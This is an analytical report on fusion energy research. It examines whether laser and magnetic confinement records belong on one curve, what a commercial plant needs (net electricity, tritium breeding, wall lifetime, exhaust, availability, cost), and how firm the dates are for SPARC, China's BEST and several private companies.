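This is a good answer to the 300 MJ, but a gain of 30 is still seven times the record and would require burning almost nine-tenths of the fuel in the present pellet. A more efficient laser also would not reduce the energy lost between the laser and the fuel. Shining the laser directly on the pellet avoids the can, but OMEGA, which does this, has not exceeded a gain of 0.03. Its laser is much smaller than NIF's, at about 0.03 MJ, so its low gain is weak evidence of what direct heating could do at NIF's scale.

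### A weapons laboratory

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended, so its weapons designers needed another way to study matter at extreme temperatures and pressures. Mordy Rosen, a physicist who worked on Shiva's targets, recalls that preserving the designers' expertise was a crucial argument for building NIF.

The high yields now serve the same purpose. On 1 October 2025 a team exposed weapons-grade plutonium to the neutrons from a 3.6 MJ shot, to help determine whether the new W87-1 warhead would survive a nearby nuclear explosion. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Advance Laser Upgrade* (2026), which announces the upgrade's approval, justifies it by the needs of the weapons stockpile.

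This separate purpose protected laser fusion from the cuts that hit magnetic fusion. Livermore broke ground on NIF only a year after Congress made its deepest cut to the magnetic budget. That purpose also makes NIF's funding and schedule depend on the needs of weapons designers, who can use a high-yield shot whether or not it leads to a power station.

### Should the two curves be joined?

Wurzel and Hsu put magnetic and laser results on the same charts. They acknowledge that the two confinement times have different physical meanings, but argue that both lead to comparable measures of progress towards energy gain. Sharing charts is reasonable because theirs give each method its own thresholds, but it doesn't justify drawing a single record line from T-3 through TFTR to NIF.

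For a laser shot, the confinement time is the time during which the fuel burns at more than half its peak rate, not a measure of heat loss. Physicists also have to choose how to compare that time with the ideal formula, and the choice changes the joined curve considerably. In their 2022 survey, Wurzel and Hsu divided the measured burn time by three. In the 2025 update they left it alone and raised the laser ignition threshold threefold instead. Neither the experiments nor their distance from ignition changed, but every affected laser point moved up relative to the tokamaks:

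| | 2022 survey | 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| NIF's record of August 2017 (keV s per cubic metre) | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10²² |
| Rise since TFTR's record | 7-fold | 22-fold |
| Doubling time since 1995 | 7.9 years | 5.1 years |

OMEGA's best value, 1.7 × 10²¹ in 2022, is twice TFTR's record by the newer method and below it by the older one.

The same triple product also buys very different gains:

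| Shot | Triple product (keV s per cubic metre) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| JET, 1997 | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.63 |
| TFTR, 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.16 |
| OMEGA, 2022 | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 0.02 |
| NIF, August 2017 | 1.7 × 10²² | 0.03 |

NIF's triple product in 2017 was 36 times JET's, but its gain was about a twentieth of JET's. A laser loses so much energy on the way to the fuel that it has to ignite the pellet to reach a gain of 1, whereas a tokamak can reach that gain well before ignition. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a laser power plant would need a gain of roughly 100, compared with 20 for a magnetic one.

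In 2017, NIF's fusion output was 3 per cent of the laser energy and about 0.02 per cent of the electricity it used. Yet someone who joined the curves that year would have found an 850,000-fold rise in the triple product since 1969, with a doubling every 2.4 years. The latest value would have been more than three times the 5 × 10²¹ that a tokamak power plant needs, so commercial fusion would have seemed overdue. After 2017, the joined curve would have shown no progress, although NIF's gain rose more than 100-fold.

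Joining the laser results to the magnetic fusion curve would also make it look as if fusion energy research kept advancing after its budget fell, but the later points came from a separately funded weapons program. Anyone using the curve to judge what a given amount of spending on magnetic fusion could achieve should leave out the laser points.

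## What does a commercial power plant need besides a high triple product?

A machine that reaches the triple product for ignition might still not generate more electricity than it uses. A commercial power plant must do that, and must also breed its own tritium, withstand neutrons and heat for years, run for most of the year, and compete on price. The triple-product curve doesn't measure any of these things. Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain, economics, and social acceptance as equally important kinds of progress. They note that most private fusion companies have chosen designs with lower triple products than tokamaks have reached, because the companies expect such plants to be cheaper or easier for the public to accept.

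### From fusion power to electricity

A hypothetical plant produces 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, a gain of 10. It turns 40 per cent of its heat into electricity, its heaters deliver 40 per cent of the electricity they draw to the plasma, and its pumps, refrigerators and other equipment use another 60 MW.

1. The heating power also leaves the plasma as heat, so the plant has 550 MW of heat to use.
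2. Its turbines turn 40 per cent of that into 220 MW of electricity.
3. The heaters draw 50 / 0.4 = 125 MW.
4. After the heaters and the other equipment have taken their share, 35 MW remains for sale.

The plant uses 185 MW to run itself, so its engineering gain is 220/185, or 1.2. (Wurzel and Hsu count only the electricity sold, which makes their figure exactly 1 lower.) The same plant does much better at higher gains:

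| | Q = 10 | Q = 30 | Ignition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating power (MW) | 50 | 17 | 0 |
| Electricity generated (MW) | 220 | 207 | 200 |
| Electricity for heating (MW) | 125 | 42 | 0 |
| Electricity for other needs (MW) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Electricity for sale (MW) | 35 | 105 | 140 |
| Engineering gain | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

Raising Q from 10 to 30 triples the electricity for sale, but takes only about 30 per cent more triple product, by the formula for a uniform plasma at 15 keV. Ordinary engineering matters just as much. At Q = 10, the plant would sell 77 MW if its heaters were 60 per cent efficient. If instead its turbines converted only a third of the heat, it would generate 183 MW and use 185.

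Existing machines are much further from this point than their scientific gains suggest. JET drew about 500 MW of electricity during its 69-megajoule shot of 2023, which averaged 11.6 MW of fusion power. In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), John Holdren, a former fusion physicist who was President Obama's science adviser, estimates that this fusion power could have yielded 7 MW of electricity, about a seventieth of what JET used. He leaves out the 35 MW of heating power, which a plant would also recover as heat. Converting both to electricity at 40 per cent efficiency would give about 19 MW, or a twenty-seventh of what JET used. JET's copper magnets used much of the electricity, and superconducting magnets would need far less.

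No fusion plant has yet produced net electricity, so engineering gain has no curve to extrapolate.

### Tritium

A plant burns 56 kg of tritium a year for every 1,000 MW of fusion power, according to *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons* (2025), a proposal to make gold with fusion neutrons. A plant that supplies 1,000 MW of electricity needs about 2,800 MW of fusion power and, according to *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026), about 160 kg of tritium a year. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories (2025) gives 50–60 kg for a plant of that size, but this figure fits 1,000 MW of fusion power, not electricity.

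The world's civilian stock of tritium is about 30 kg, enough to run a commercial fusion plant for ten weeks. Nearly all of it comes from heavy-water fission reactors, which make a few kilograms a year as a by-product. Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years, so more than 5 per cent of the stock decays every year. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* projects that the stock will peak before 2030 and then shrink as those reactors retire.

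A fusion plant must therefore make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with a blanket that contains lithium. When a neutron hits a lithium-6 nucleus, the two produce helium and tritium. The breeding ratio is the amount of tritium made divided by the amount burned. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so the ratio would be 1 if every neutron reacted with a lithium-6 nucleus. Some neutrons escape through openings or are absorbed by the steel. Designers make up for these losses with a material such as beryllium or lead, whose nuclei can release two neutrons when a fast neutron hits them.

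How far above 1 the ratio must be depends mainly on how much tritium a new plant needs to start. *Global supply of tritium for fusion R&D* (2018) reports estimates from less than 1 kg to almost 20 kg for a plant with about 2,000 MW of fusion power. Such a plant would burn 84 kg a year if it ran three-quarters of the time. It would need a ratio of about 1.07 to supply a second plant with 20 kg after five years and replace the tritium that decayed in the meantime. If the second plant needed only 1 kg, a ratio of 1.003 would be enough. Real plants will also lose some tritium in their pipes and walls, and designers commonly aim for 1.05 to 1.15.

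The measured ratios are far below this, though the experiments were not built to reach it. In *BABY 1L*, Delaporte-Mathurin, Goles and colleagues (2025) at MIT placed a litre of molten lithium salt above a small neutron generator and collected the tritium. They measured a ratio of 0.0025, about seven times the 0.00036 from an earlier test with a tenth as much salt. The ratio rose because the larger volume caught more of the neutrons, though most still missed it, so these two points can't be used to predict when anyone will reach 1.

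The experiment supported the computer model that designers use, which predicted 0.0021. It also showed that adding hydrogen to the gas flowing past the salt cut the tritium recovery time from 30–60 days to a few days. This matters because tritium can't be used as fuel until it is recovered from the blanket. The next version, LIBRA, would use about 1,000 kg of salt, but *Tritium speciation and transport in molten FLiBe* (2026) still listed it as planned in November 2026.

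A plant must also recover, purify and reinject unburned fuel, because only a small part of the fuel burns before it leaves the plasma. According to Science|Business, the British project H3AT needs a four-storey building to process 100 grams of tritium. A plant supplying 1,000 MW of electricity would burn more than 400 grams a day and recycle many times that amount.

The first plants will also need tritium from outside sources to start up. Coleman and Kovari, in *Global supply of tritium for fusion R&D from heavy water reactors*, calculate that after supplying ITER, Canada might have only 7.4 kg left for a demonstration plant in 2055. Estimates of how much tritium a plant needs to start vary so widely that this could be enough for several plants or for none.

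### Neutron damage

Fast neutrons carry four-fifths of the energy from D-T fusion out of the plasma and knock atoms out of place in the surrounding steel. Engineers measure this damage in displacements per atom, the average number of times each atom has moved. As a rule of thumb, a neutron load of 1 MW per square metre causes about ten displacements per atom in a year at full power. A power plant's inner wall might face one or two times that load. ITER's inner wall will receive at most about three displacements per atom in its whole life.

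The neutrons also create helium inside the steel, where it collects in bubbles and makes the metal brittle. Engineers can test steel to high displacement counts in fission reactors, but the slower neutrons there produce much less helium in most steels. No existing neutron source matches both the neutron energy and the dose in a fusion power plant. IFMIF-DONES, a facility under construction near Granada in Spain, should come closer by firing deuterium nuclei at liquid lithium. Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026) lists it among the projects that the European Union's fusion organisation contributes to.

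Until such a facility runs, nobody can measure how long a wall would last, so there is no trend in wall lifetime either. A plant could run with a wall that wears out quickly, but the wall would have to be replaced more often.

### Exhaust heat

The alpha particles and the heaters add energy to the plasma, and that energy has to leave through the plasma's edge. In the 500 MW example, the alpha particles supply 100 MW and the heaters 50 MW, so 150 MW has to leave. A tokamak's magnetic field carries much of this power to metal plates in the divertor, the exhaust chamber below the plasma.

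ITER is designed for the same fusion and heating power, and its tungsten plates can take about 10 MW per square metre continuously. At that limit, 150 MW would have to spread over 15 square metres, which is a strip 40 centimetres wide around a ring with a radius of 6 metres. The magnetic field tends to concentrate the heat on strips only a few centimetres wide. ITER's operators therefore plan to inject a gas such as neon, which radiates most of the heat over a larger area before it reaches the plates. Too much of the gas would also cool the centre of the plasma.

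Tokamaks have tested this method, but not for long at the power of a commercial plant. The French tokamak WEST sustained a plasma for 22 minutes with 2 MW of heating, about 1/75 of the heat in the example. Laboratories report exhaust results for each machine separately, and the field has no standard record of them comparable to the one for the triple product.

### Running all year

Cost studies usually assume that a fusion plant will generate 75 to 90 per cent of the electricity it would produce at full power all year. Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026) collected 56 such studies in *Too cheap to meter?* and found that 75 per cent was typical for magnetic fusion, equivalent to 6,570 hours a year at full power.

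Fusion machines have improved at sustaining plasmas, but the rate depends on what one measures. The Chinese tokamak EAST held a plasma in H-mode for 101 seconds in 2017, 403 seconds in 2023 and 1,066 seconds in January 2025, so its record doubled about every 2.2 years. These plasmas produced almost no fusion power, and long plasmas are much easier to sustain at low power. In 2003 TRIAM-1M, a small Japanese tokamak, sustained a faint plasma for more than five hours. A better measure for a power plant is the fusion energy released in one shot. JET's best was 22 megajoules in 1997 and 69 in 2023, a doubling every 16 years. The 500 MW plant would release 69 megajoules every 0.14 seconds. JET's copper coils limited the length of its shots, so a new machine could improve on its record quickly.

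A laser fusion plant would instead need to fire rapidly and use cheap pellets. Holdren says NIF is lucky to fire two shots a day, whereas a plant would need about ten a second, more than 400,000 times as many. He recalls that NIF's pellets cost around $10,000 each. If each shot at a plant released 100 megajoules and 40 per cent of that became electricity, the shot would produce 11 kilowatt-hours, worth about a dollar. Each pellet could therefore cost no more than a few cents, and the plant would need some 300 million a year.

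Maintenance also limits running time. Neutrons make the steel around the plasma so radioactive that robots must do the repairs. If the wall lasts two years at full power, a plant that is to run 75 per cent of the time can be shut for a total of at most eight months in each cycle, including all other repairs. JET was shut from October 2009 to August 2011 while its operators replaced the wall and made other upgrades. A plant that needed that long would run only about half the time. This was a research machine's first wall replacement, and a plant designed for quick replacement should do better, but no one has yet replaced the wall of a machine after years of fusion at full power.

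### What would the electricity cost?

Böhnlein and colleagues, energy economists in Berlin, converted the estimates in their 56 studies to 2018 dollars. The average estimated construction cost was about $12,600 per kilowatt for a first magnetic fusion plant and $6,100 for a tenth plant. The economists used the spread of estimates to simulate 10,000 plants of each kind. With a 7 per cent cost of capital, electricity cost $207 per megawatt-hour from a typical first plant and $115 from a typical tenth plant. Construction accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the first plant's figure and about three-quarters of the tenth's, and operation accounts for the rest. Financing therefore matters a great deal. Lowering the cost of capital to 3 or 5 per cent would cut the cost of electricity by 19 to 38 per cent.

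These estimates are based on designs because nobody has built a commercial fusion plant. They also leave out waste, decommissioning and replacement parts, although regularly replacing the wall could be one of the plant's larger expenses.

Fusion companies are aiming much lower. Live in the Future's *Fusion Power Needs 34 Capacity Doublings to Halve Its Cost* says most start-ups target $50–80 per megawatt-hour for their first commercial plants. The table compares these figures with the present cost of renewables:

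| Source of electricity | Cost ($ per megawatt-hour) |
|---|---|
| Fusion, companies' targets for first plants | 50–80 |
| Fusion, published estimates for a first plant | 207 (2018 dollars) |
| Fusion, published estimates for a tenth plant | 115 (2018 dollars) |
| Solar with a four-hour battery | 45–60 |
| Round-the-clock solar with storage, best regions | 54–82 |
| Solar and batteries, available 90% of the time | 105 |
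| Wind, solar and batteries, available 90% of the time | 86 |

The four-hour battery figure also comes from Live in the Future. The International Renewable Energy Agency calculated the round-the-clock range, according to ee-news.ch's *Irena*. Joule Post's *Adding Wind to Solar and Batteries Cuts Firm Power Cost 18%* (2026) reports the last two rows, which are worldwide medians from a test against ten years of hourly weather.

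Fusion is most fairly compared with the last two rows, because its supporters value it for steady power. Inflation since 2018 adds about 30 per cent to the fusion estimates, raising the figure for the tenth plant to roughly $150, well above the $86 for wind, solar and batteries. Fusion could still be worth building where land, wind or winter sun is scarce.

Fusion looks more competitive against fission. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion for 2,200 MW, or $16,000 per kilowatt including financing. World Nuclear News' *State support needed to make new Swiss reactors viable, report says* (2026) describes how new reactors in Switzerland would not compete without state support and lower construction costs. But people also expected fission to be cheap before they had built many plants, and Holdren, who worked on several cost studies, expects fusion to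 struggle to undercut fission.

### How quickly could the cost fall?

An experience rate is the percentage by which a technology's cost falls each time the total capacity ever built doubles. At a rate of 20 per cent, each doubling cuts the cost to 80 per cent of its previous level, so the cost halves after about three doublings.

In April 2026 Tang, Noll and Schmidt, of the university ETH Zurich, published an estimate of 2 to 8 per cent for fusion in *Nature Energy*. Energy models and investors had usually assumed 8 to 20 per cent. Tang, quoted in IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*, calls it the first range backed by evidence. (Böhnlein and colleagues cite the study as supporting 8 to 20 per cent, which is the range it criticises.)

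| Technology | Experience rate | Doublings to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 23% | 2.7 |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 20% | 3.1 |
| Onshore wind | 12% | 5.4 |
| Fusion, upper estimate | 8% | 8.3 |
| Fusion, lower estimate | 2% | 34 |
| Fission | 2% | 34 |

There are no fusion plants to study, so the ETH team looked at technologies whose costs are known. Large units, complex designs and a need to adapt each unit to its site tend to go with low experience rates. The team interviewed experts to place fusion on these three scales, and one expert called its complexity "literally off the scale". Live in the Future reports that tokamaks and laser plants both came out near the bottom of the range of experience rates.

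Bob Mumgaard, the head of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the American company building SPARC, objects that the researchers have no ties to fusion and never spoke to industry leaders, according to C3 News Mag. This matters if the experts misjudged how complex the newest designs are, but it doesn't weaken the link between complexity and slow learning. Egemen Kolemen, a Princeton physicist, objects more broadly that analysts once expected solar power to stay expensive, and then mass production in China brought the price down. But solar panels are small, simple and identical, so the ETH method would have given them a high experience rate. The study's sample is a bigger weakness. Fission has ranged from rising costs to an experience rate of 15 per cent, depending on the country and the design, so the study's range of 2 to 8 per cent is probably too narrow.

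The published cost estimates imply much faster learning. Böhnlein and colleagues calculate that the fall in estimated cost from the first magnetic fusion plant to the tenth implies a learning rate of 19.5 per cent. This rate may be somewhat too high, because the first-plant estimates include the cost of ITER, an experiment. They calculate a rate of 30 per cent for laser fusion, but they had no cost estimates for a first laser plant, so they added 30 per cent to those for a first magnetic plant.

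If the first plant costs $12,600 per kilowatt, the tenth would cost $9,500–11,800 under the ETH range, not $6,100. If the whole cost of electricity fell at the same rates, electricity from the tenth plant would cost $157–193 per megawatt-hour in 2018 dollars. When costs fall this slowly, fusion can compete only if the first plants are already fairly cheap.

### How fast could plants multiply?

Niek Lopes Cardozo, a fusion physicist at Eindhoven University of Technology, argues that even successful fusion plants would take decades to supply much energy. ITER's *In terms of development, is fusion really different?* reports a talk in which he divided the growth of every energy source into two phases. For the first 30 to 50 years, capacity grows exponentially with help from subsidies, but the source has not yet produced as much energy as has been put into it. Growth then becomes linear for another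 30 to 50 years, and the source becomes competitive.

Large plants make the first phase slow. Going from one 1,000 MW plant to 1,000 of them, roughly a tenth of the world's present generating capacity, takes ten doublings. Cost studies typically assume that a plant takes six years to build, so ten doublings would take 60 years if the industry waited for each generation to start running before it built the next. Ordering plants before the previous ones had run would be faster, but would repeat their mistakes. At the ETH rates, the ten doublings would lower the cost by 18 to 57 per cent.

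A commercial power plant first needs funding. Lopes Cardozo estimated that the world spent about €2 billion a year on fusion and said this must double about every five years for fusion to reach the grid before 2060. At that rate, annual spending would reach €128 billion after 30 years, and total spending over that period would be about €900 billion.

Electricity sales would not cover the cost of construction during this phase. The shortfall can be estimated from the Berlin study's figures for a tenth plant, assuming that the fleet doubles every five years and sells its electricity at $115 per megawatt-hour. For each 1,000 MW already running, the industry would earn about $0.55 billion a year after running costs and spend about $1.3 billion a year on construction. It could pay for its own growth only if the fleet took about nine and a half years or longer to double.

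Makers of smaller machines reply that they can avoid much of this by building cheaper units more often. Gardner of Reuters reports that Commonwealth's first commercial plant, ARC, is to supply 400 MW, less than half the output of a typical fission reactor. According to Live in the Future, the company estimates that ARC will cost $2.5 billion, or $6,250 per kilowatt. That is less than the published studies' inflation-adjusted estimates for even a tenth plant. According to ChinaTalk's *Fusion's DeepSeek Moment?*, the Shanghai company Energy Singularity built its first tokamak for $16 million and expects a larger one, intended to exceed Q = 10, to cost $420 million, about a fiftieth of ITER's cost.

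Low prices for experiments are encouraging, but they don't cover a breeding blanket, turbines or years of maintenance. SPARC's budget had also grown from $400 million to about $500 million by the time it was 65 per cent complete. Smaller units reduce the loss if one design fails and give engineers more chances to learn, but their effect on cost is modest. Starting from 400 MW instead of 1,000 MW adds only 1.3 doublings on the way to the same total capacity, which lowers the cost by another 10 per cent at most with the ETH rates. Faster construction does more to narrow the gap between spending and revenue. If a plant took three years to build instead of six, an industry doubling every five years would spend a little under twice what it earned, compared with almost two and a half times.

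## When could new machines raise the record, and how firm are their dates?

SPARC, the tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, will probably be the next machine to beat TFTR's record. The company projects a triple product of about 6 × 10²¹ keV s per cubic metre, nearly eight times the record, and Wurzel and Hsu give 2027 as the date for reaching it. SPARC is almost complete, so its start-up date is fairly firm, but the machine could take years to reach full performance. China plans to burn D-T fuel in a new tokamak, BEST, around 2030. The other well-funded companies have published triple products far below the threshold for Q = 1, or none at all.

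### Why a stronger field allows a smaller tokamak

A magnetic field exerts a pressure proportional to the square of its strength, B. A tokamak plasma becomes unstable when its own pressure exceeds a few per cent of the field's, so doubling the field allows four times the plasma pressure. Between 10 and 20 keV, the fusion power from each cubic metre rises roughly as the square of the plasma pressure, which gives:

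**fusion power per cubic metre ∝ B⁴**

Doubling the field therefore allows 16 times the power from the same volume. *ARC* (2014), a design study for a power plant, used a stronger field to reach a designed 500 MW of fusion power, as much as ITER, in about a tenth of ITER's volume. ARC's field was 9 tesla and ITER's is 5.3. Since (9/5.3)⁴ is 8.3, the formula explains most of the difference in volume.

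The magnetic field may matter mainly because it lets the plasma carry more current. *Revisiting confinement scalings and fusion performance with a perspective optimized for extrapolation* (Butt, Verdoolaege and colleagues, 2026) found that the triple product rises roughly as the square of the current and that the field has little direct effect. But the largest stable current grows with the field, so the B⁴ rule still holds at a fixed margin of stability. On this view, the record stopped rising in the 1990s because nobody built a tokamak that could use a larger current.

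Butt and colleagues estimate that a tokamak producing 500 MW of fusion power needs a radius of about 2.8 metres with the new magnets and 6.3 metres with magnets like ITER's. For 2,000 MW, the radii are 5 and 10 metres. They call these estimates crude lower bounds because the calculations leave out the breeding blanket, the shielding and the stresses on the coils.

### The new magnets

Copper coils gave some earlier tokamaks about 8 tesla in the plasma, but only in short pulses. Superconducting coils have no resistance, so they don't overheat. But the niobium-tin in ITER's main coils limits the field in the plasma to about 5.5 tesla, according to *The SPARC Toroidal Field Model Coil Program* (Hartwig, Vieira and colleagues, 2023). Tokamaks with such magnets usually need a radius of 6 to 9 metres.

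High-temperature superconductors work at higher temperatures than niobium-tin and, more importantly for fusion, in much stronger magnetic fields. SPARC uses one called REBCO, a copper-oxide ceramic deposited on metal tape. Researchers discovered REBCO in 1987, but manufacturers only recently learned to make enough good tape for large magnets.

In 2021 MIT and Commonwealth tested a 10-tonne coil containing 270 kilometres of the tape. It ran at 20 degrees above absolute zero and reached 20.1 tesla at the conductor. Coils of this strength produce a weaker field in the plasma, of 8 to 12 tesla. The team then deliberately made the coil lose its superconductivity, an event called a quench, and the heat damaged part of it. They had not optimised this coil to survive a quench, but a power plant would need magnets that can.

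Strong fields also put great stress on the machine. At 20 tesla the magnetic pressure is nearly 1,600 times atmospheric pressure, and the steel that resists it takes up space. Federici and colleagues argue that this steel largely cancels the saving in size, while Creely and colleagues reply that the result depends on the choice of steel and coil layout.

Auclair, Boudes and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of mechanical constraints on tokamak design*, examined the dispute with a model of a 2,000 MW plant. With ordinary steel and coils that wedge against each other, they found no workable design above 20 tesla at the coil. With stronger steel, coils that rest on the central magnet, and other favourable choices, a radius below 4 metres looked feasible, though the model leaves out the sideways forces on the coils. Compact power plants therefore depend on combining several new techniques. These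 constraints affect SPARC less, because it runs for seconds and has no breeding blanket.

### SPARC's design

The table compares SPARC's design values with ITER's. Wurzel and Hsu give the densities, temperatures and confinement times, and *The SPARC Primary Reference Discharge defined by cfsPOPCON* (2023) gives most of SPARC's other figures.

| | SPARC | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field (tesla) | 12.2 | 5.3 |
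| Radius of the ring (metres) | 1.85 | 6.2 |
| Plasma current (million amperes) | 8.7 | 15 |
| Central density (10²⁰ per cubic metre) | 4 | 1 |
| Central temperature (keV) | 20 | 20 |
| Confinement time (s) | 0.77 | 3.7 |
| Triple product (keV s per cubic metre) | 6.2 × 10²¹ | 7.4 × 10²¹ |
| Fusion power (MW) | 140 | 500 |
| Gain | 11 | 10 |

SPARC should nearly match ITER's triple product in about a fortieth of the volume. Its plasma would lose heat almost five times faster than ITER's but would be four times denser.

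If fusion power density scales with the fourth power of the magnetic field (B⁴), SPARC could produce 28 times as much power per cubic metre as ITER. Its designers chose about ten times as much, partly because the magnets limit SPARC to 140 MW in a ten-second shot. The lower power density leaves some margin before the plasma's pressure makes it unstable.

### How reliable is the predicted gain?

The predicted gain of 11 is 140 MW of fusion power divided by 12.8 MW of heating, of which radio waves supply 11.1 MW and the plasma current supplies 1.7 MW. The heating figure depends on the confinement time, which the designers took from the standard confinement law.

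That law has an error of about 15 per cent, which is enough to change SPARC's gain greatly. According to Saltzman, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of model uncertainty on SPARC operating scenario predictions with empirical modeling*, the gain drops to about 4 if the confinement time is 15 per cent shorter than predicted, and the plasma ignites if it is 15 per cent longer. The effect is large because at a gain of 11, alpha particles already supply more than two-thirds of the heating. External heating supplies the rest, so it must change by a large fraction to offset a small change in heat loss.

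Saltzman and colleagues, who work at MIT and Commonwealth, then simulated thousands of possible SPARCs, drawing confinement, impurities and other uncertain quantities at random from plausible ranges. In 58 per cent of cases, some combination of density and temperature gave a gain above 2 with the heating SPARC will have. The share fell to 33 per cent when they assumed 15 per cent worse confinement on average, and to 29 per cent when they assumed the plasma needed 30 per cent more power to enter H-mode. These percentages depend on the assumed ranges, so they are not real odds of success, but they show that a gain of 11 is far from assured.

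Butt and colleagues offer a reason to expect worse confinement. They ordered past tokamaks by start date and tested which kind of formula, fitted only to the earlier machines, best predicted the next one. Formulas with three to five variables did best, depending on the error measure, and those with nine did worse. They also found that tokamaks with metal walls, which SPARC will have, confine heat about 10 to 15 per cent less well.

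The table shows how their alternative formulas would change SPARC's triple product. The last column is the average doubling time from TFTR's record in February 1995 if SPARC reached that triple product in mid-2027.

| Formula | Confinement time (s) | Triple product (keV s per cubic metre) | Rise since TFTR | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard law | 0.77 | 6.2 × 10²¹ | 7.8-fold | 11 |
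| Three variables | 0.68 | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 6.1-fold | 12 |
| Four variables | 0.58 | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 4.3-fold | 15 |
| Metal-walled machines only | 0.52 | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 3.9-fold | 17 |

The last formula is the weakest because it is based on few machines of similar size. It would still give a triple product almost four times TFTR's record and about three times the 10²¹ that a tokamak needs for Q = 1. So if SPARC reaches H-mode, it can break the record and pass breakeven without matching the standard law.

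Even the best case would not restore the old pace. The record would jump nearly eightfold at once, but its doubling time since 1995 would still average 11 years, compared with 1.7 years in the period before.

The company is more confident than these studies suggest. Company vice president Phil Snyder calls Q > 1 "not an extremely difficult milestone" in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), an article on the company's site. The assessments differ partly because Snyder means a gain above 1, while Saltzman and colleagues tested for a gain of 2.

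Shankland describes two ways to get there. One uses the full field without H-mode, which is simpler to operate. Butt and colleagues doubt this route because recent modelling gives Q > 1 only with an unusually hot, dense plasma edge, and they call it "a daunting task for any machine". The other uses H-mode at a lower field. *Integrated Modeling of SPARC H-mode Scenarios* (Muraca, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) found that this could exceed breakeven at 8 tesla if little tungsten contaminated the plasma. At full field, also with little tungsten, the simulations consistently gave gains above 5.

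### When will SPARC run?

In March 2024 the builders expected to finish SPARC by 2025 and produce a first plasma in 2026, according to *Core performance predictions in projected SPARC first-campaign plasmas with nonlinear CGYRO* (2024). They missed the first date by at least seven months. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reported that the company was still finalising the assembly in August 2026, according to its head. On 28 August Shankland wrote that the company would start operating SPARC "in coming months" and had tested 13 of the 18 large coils needed to surround the plasma. A first plasma in late 2026 or early 2027 would be a short delay for a fusion project.

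However, the first plasma will not break any record. The operators plan to raise the power gradually and attempt Q > 1 at the end of the first campaign. Q > 1 requires a triple product of roughly 10²¹, only about a quarter above TFTR's. The 6 × 10²¹ figure is for the full-power H-mode shots planned for later.

JET took more than eight years from its first plasma to its record triple product, and TFTR took about twelve. SPARC should be faster, because its operators start with H-mode and decades of experience that those teams lacked. A gain above 1 in 2027 is possible, but reaching the full design triple product that same year would be much faster than JET or TFTR. If SPARC took as long as JET, it would reach that value around 2035, and the record's average doubling time since 1995 would be about 14 years.

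### China's BEST

Chinese engineers are building BEST, a tokamak in Hefei, to study long D-T burns under reactor conditions. By 1 October 2026, workers had installed four sections of the main machine and begun fitting the vacuum vessel, thermal shield and magnets around one another, according to 陈's *紧凑型聚变能实验装置项目园区交付使用* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. Global Times' *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use* (2026) describes the assembly as more than half complete.

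The builders aim to finish BEST by the end of 2027 and demonstrate electricity generation from D-T fusion around 2030, according to 财联社's *“人造太阳”建设，有新进展* (2026). The demonstration could use far more electricity than it generates, so it would not necessarily exceed engineering breakeven. Wurzel and Hsu list no projected triple product for BEST. The construction date is plausible, but a D-T burn by 2030 would leave little more than two years for commissioning.

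### Companies with other designs

Most other fusion companies are much further from breakeven. The table shows the best published triple product that Wurzel and Hsu list for each of four of them, and how many times higher it would have to be to reach 10²¹.

| Company | Machine and year | Temperature (keV) | Triple product (keV s per cubic metre) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokamak Energy | ST40, 2022 | 9.6 | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ | 160-fold |
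| Zap Energy | FuZE, 2022 | 2.4 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 800-fold |
| TAE Technologies | C-2W, 2021 | 3.5 | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 4,300-fold |
| General Fusion | PI3, 2021 | 0.4 | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 5,300-fold |

The shortfalls are rough, because the 10²¹ figure is for a tokamak at about 20 keV. They also understate the problem for the three cooler machines, which must first become several times hotter.

TAE holds its plasma in a ring whose own current creates much of the confining field. Its triple product rose 57-fold between the results listed for 2017 and 2021, doubling every eight months. In 2019 its chief executive spoke of bringing a reactor to market within five years, but the triple product would have to double 12 more times to reach 10²¹. That would take 11 years from 2021 at the tokamaks' fastest pace, from 1969 to 1978, and about 20 at their average pace. TAE also wants to fuse hydrogen with boron eventually,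 which is much harder than fusing D-T.

Zap sends a current through a thin column of plasma, and the current's magnetic field squeezes the column. Zap's figure is the least certain in the table. Nobody measured the confinement time, so Wurzel and Hsu assume it is one microsecond, the time the plasma takes to flow along the column. They also assume that the ions are as hot as the electrons.

General Fusion plans to heat plasma by crushing it inside a collapsing metal wall. This works only if the wall compresses the plasma before its heat escapes. In a 2018 test, explosives drove the wall inward in 139 microseconds, and the density rose almost 200-fold at its peak. But the electrons lost their heat in about 50 microseconds, so the ion temperature rose only from 0.60 to 0.63 keV. The later PI3 machine does not compress its plasma, but it holds heat for 12 milliseconds, about 140 times as long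 as the 2018 plasma did before compression, which would allow a much slower wall. In 2021 the company announced a large demonstration machine in England, to start running around 2025, but it later switched to a smaller one in Canada.

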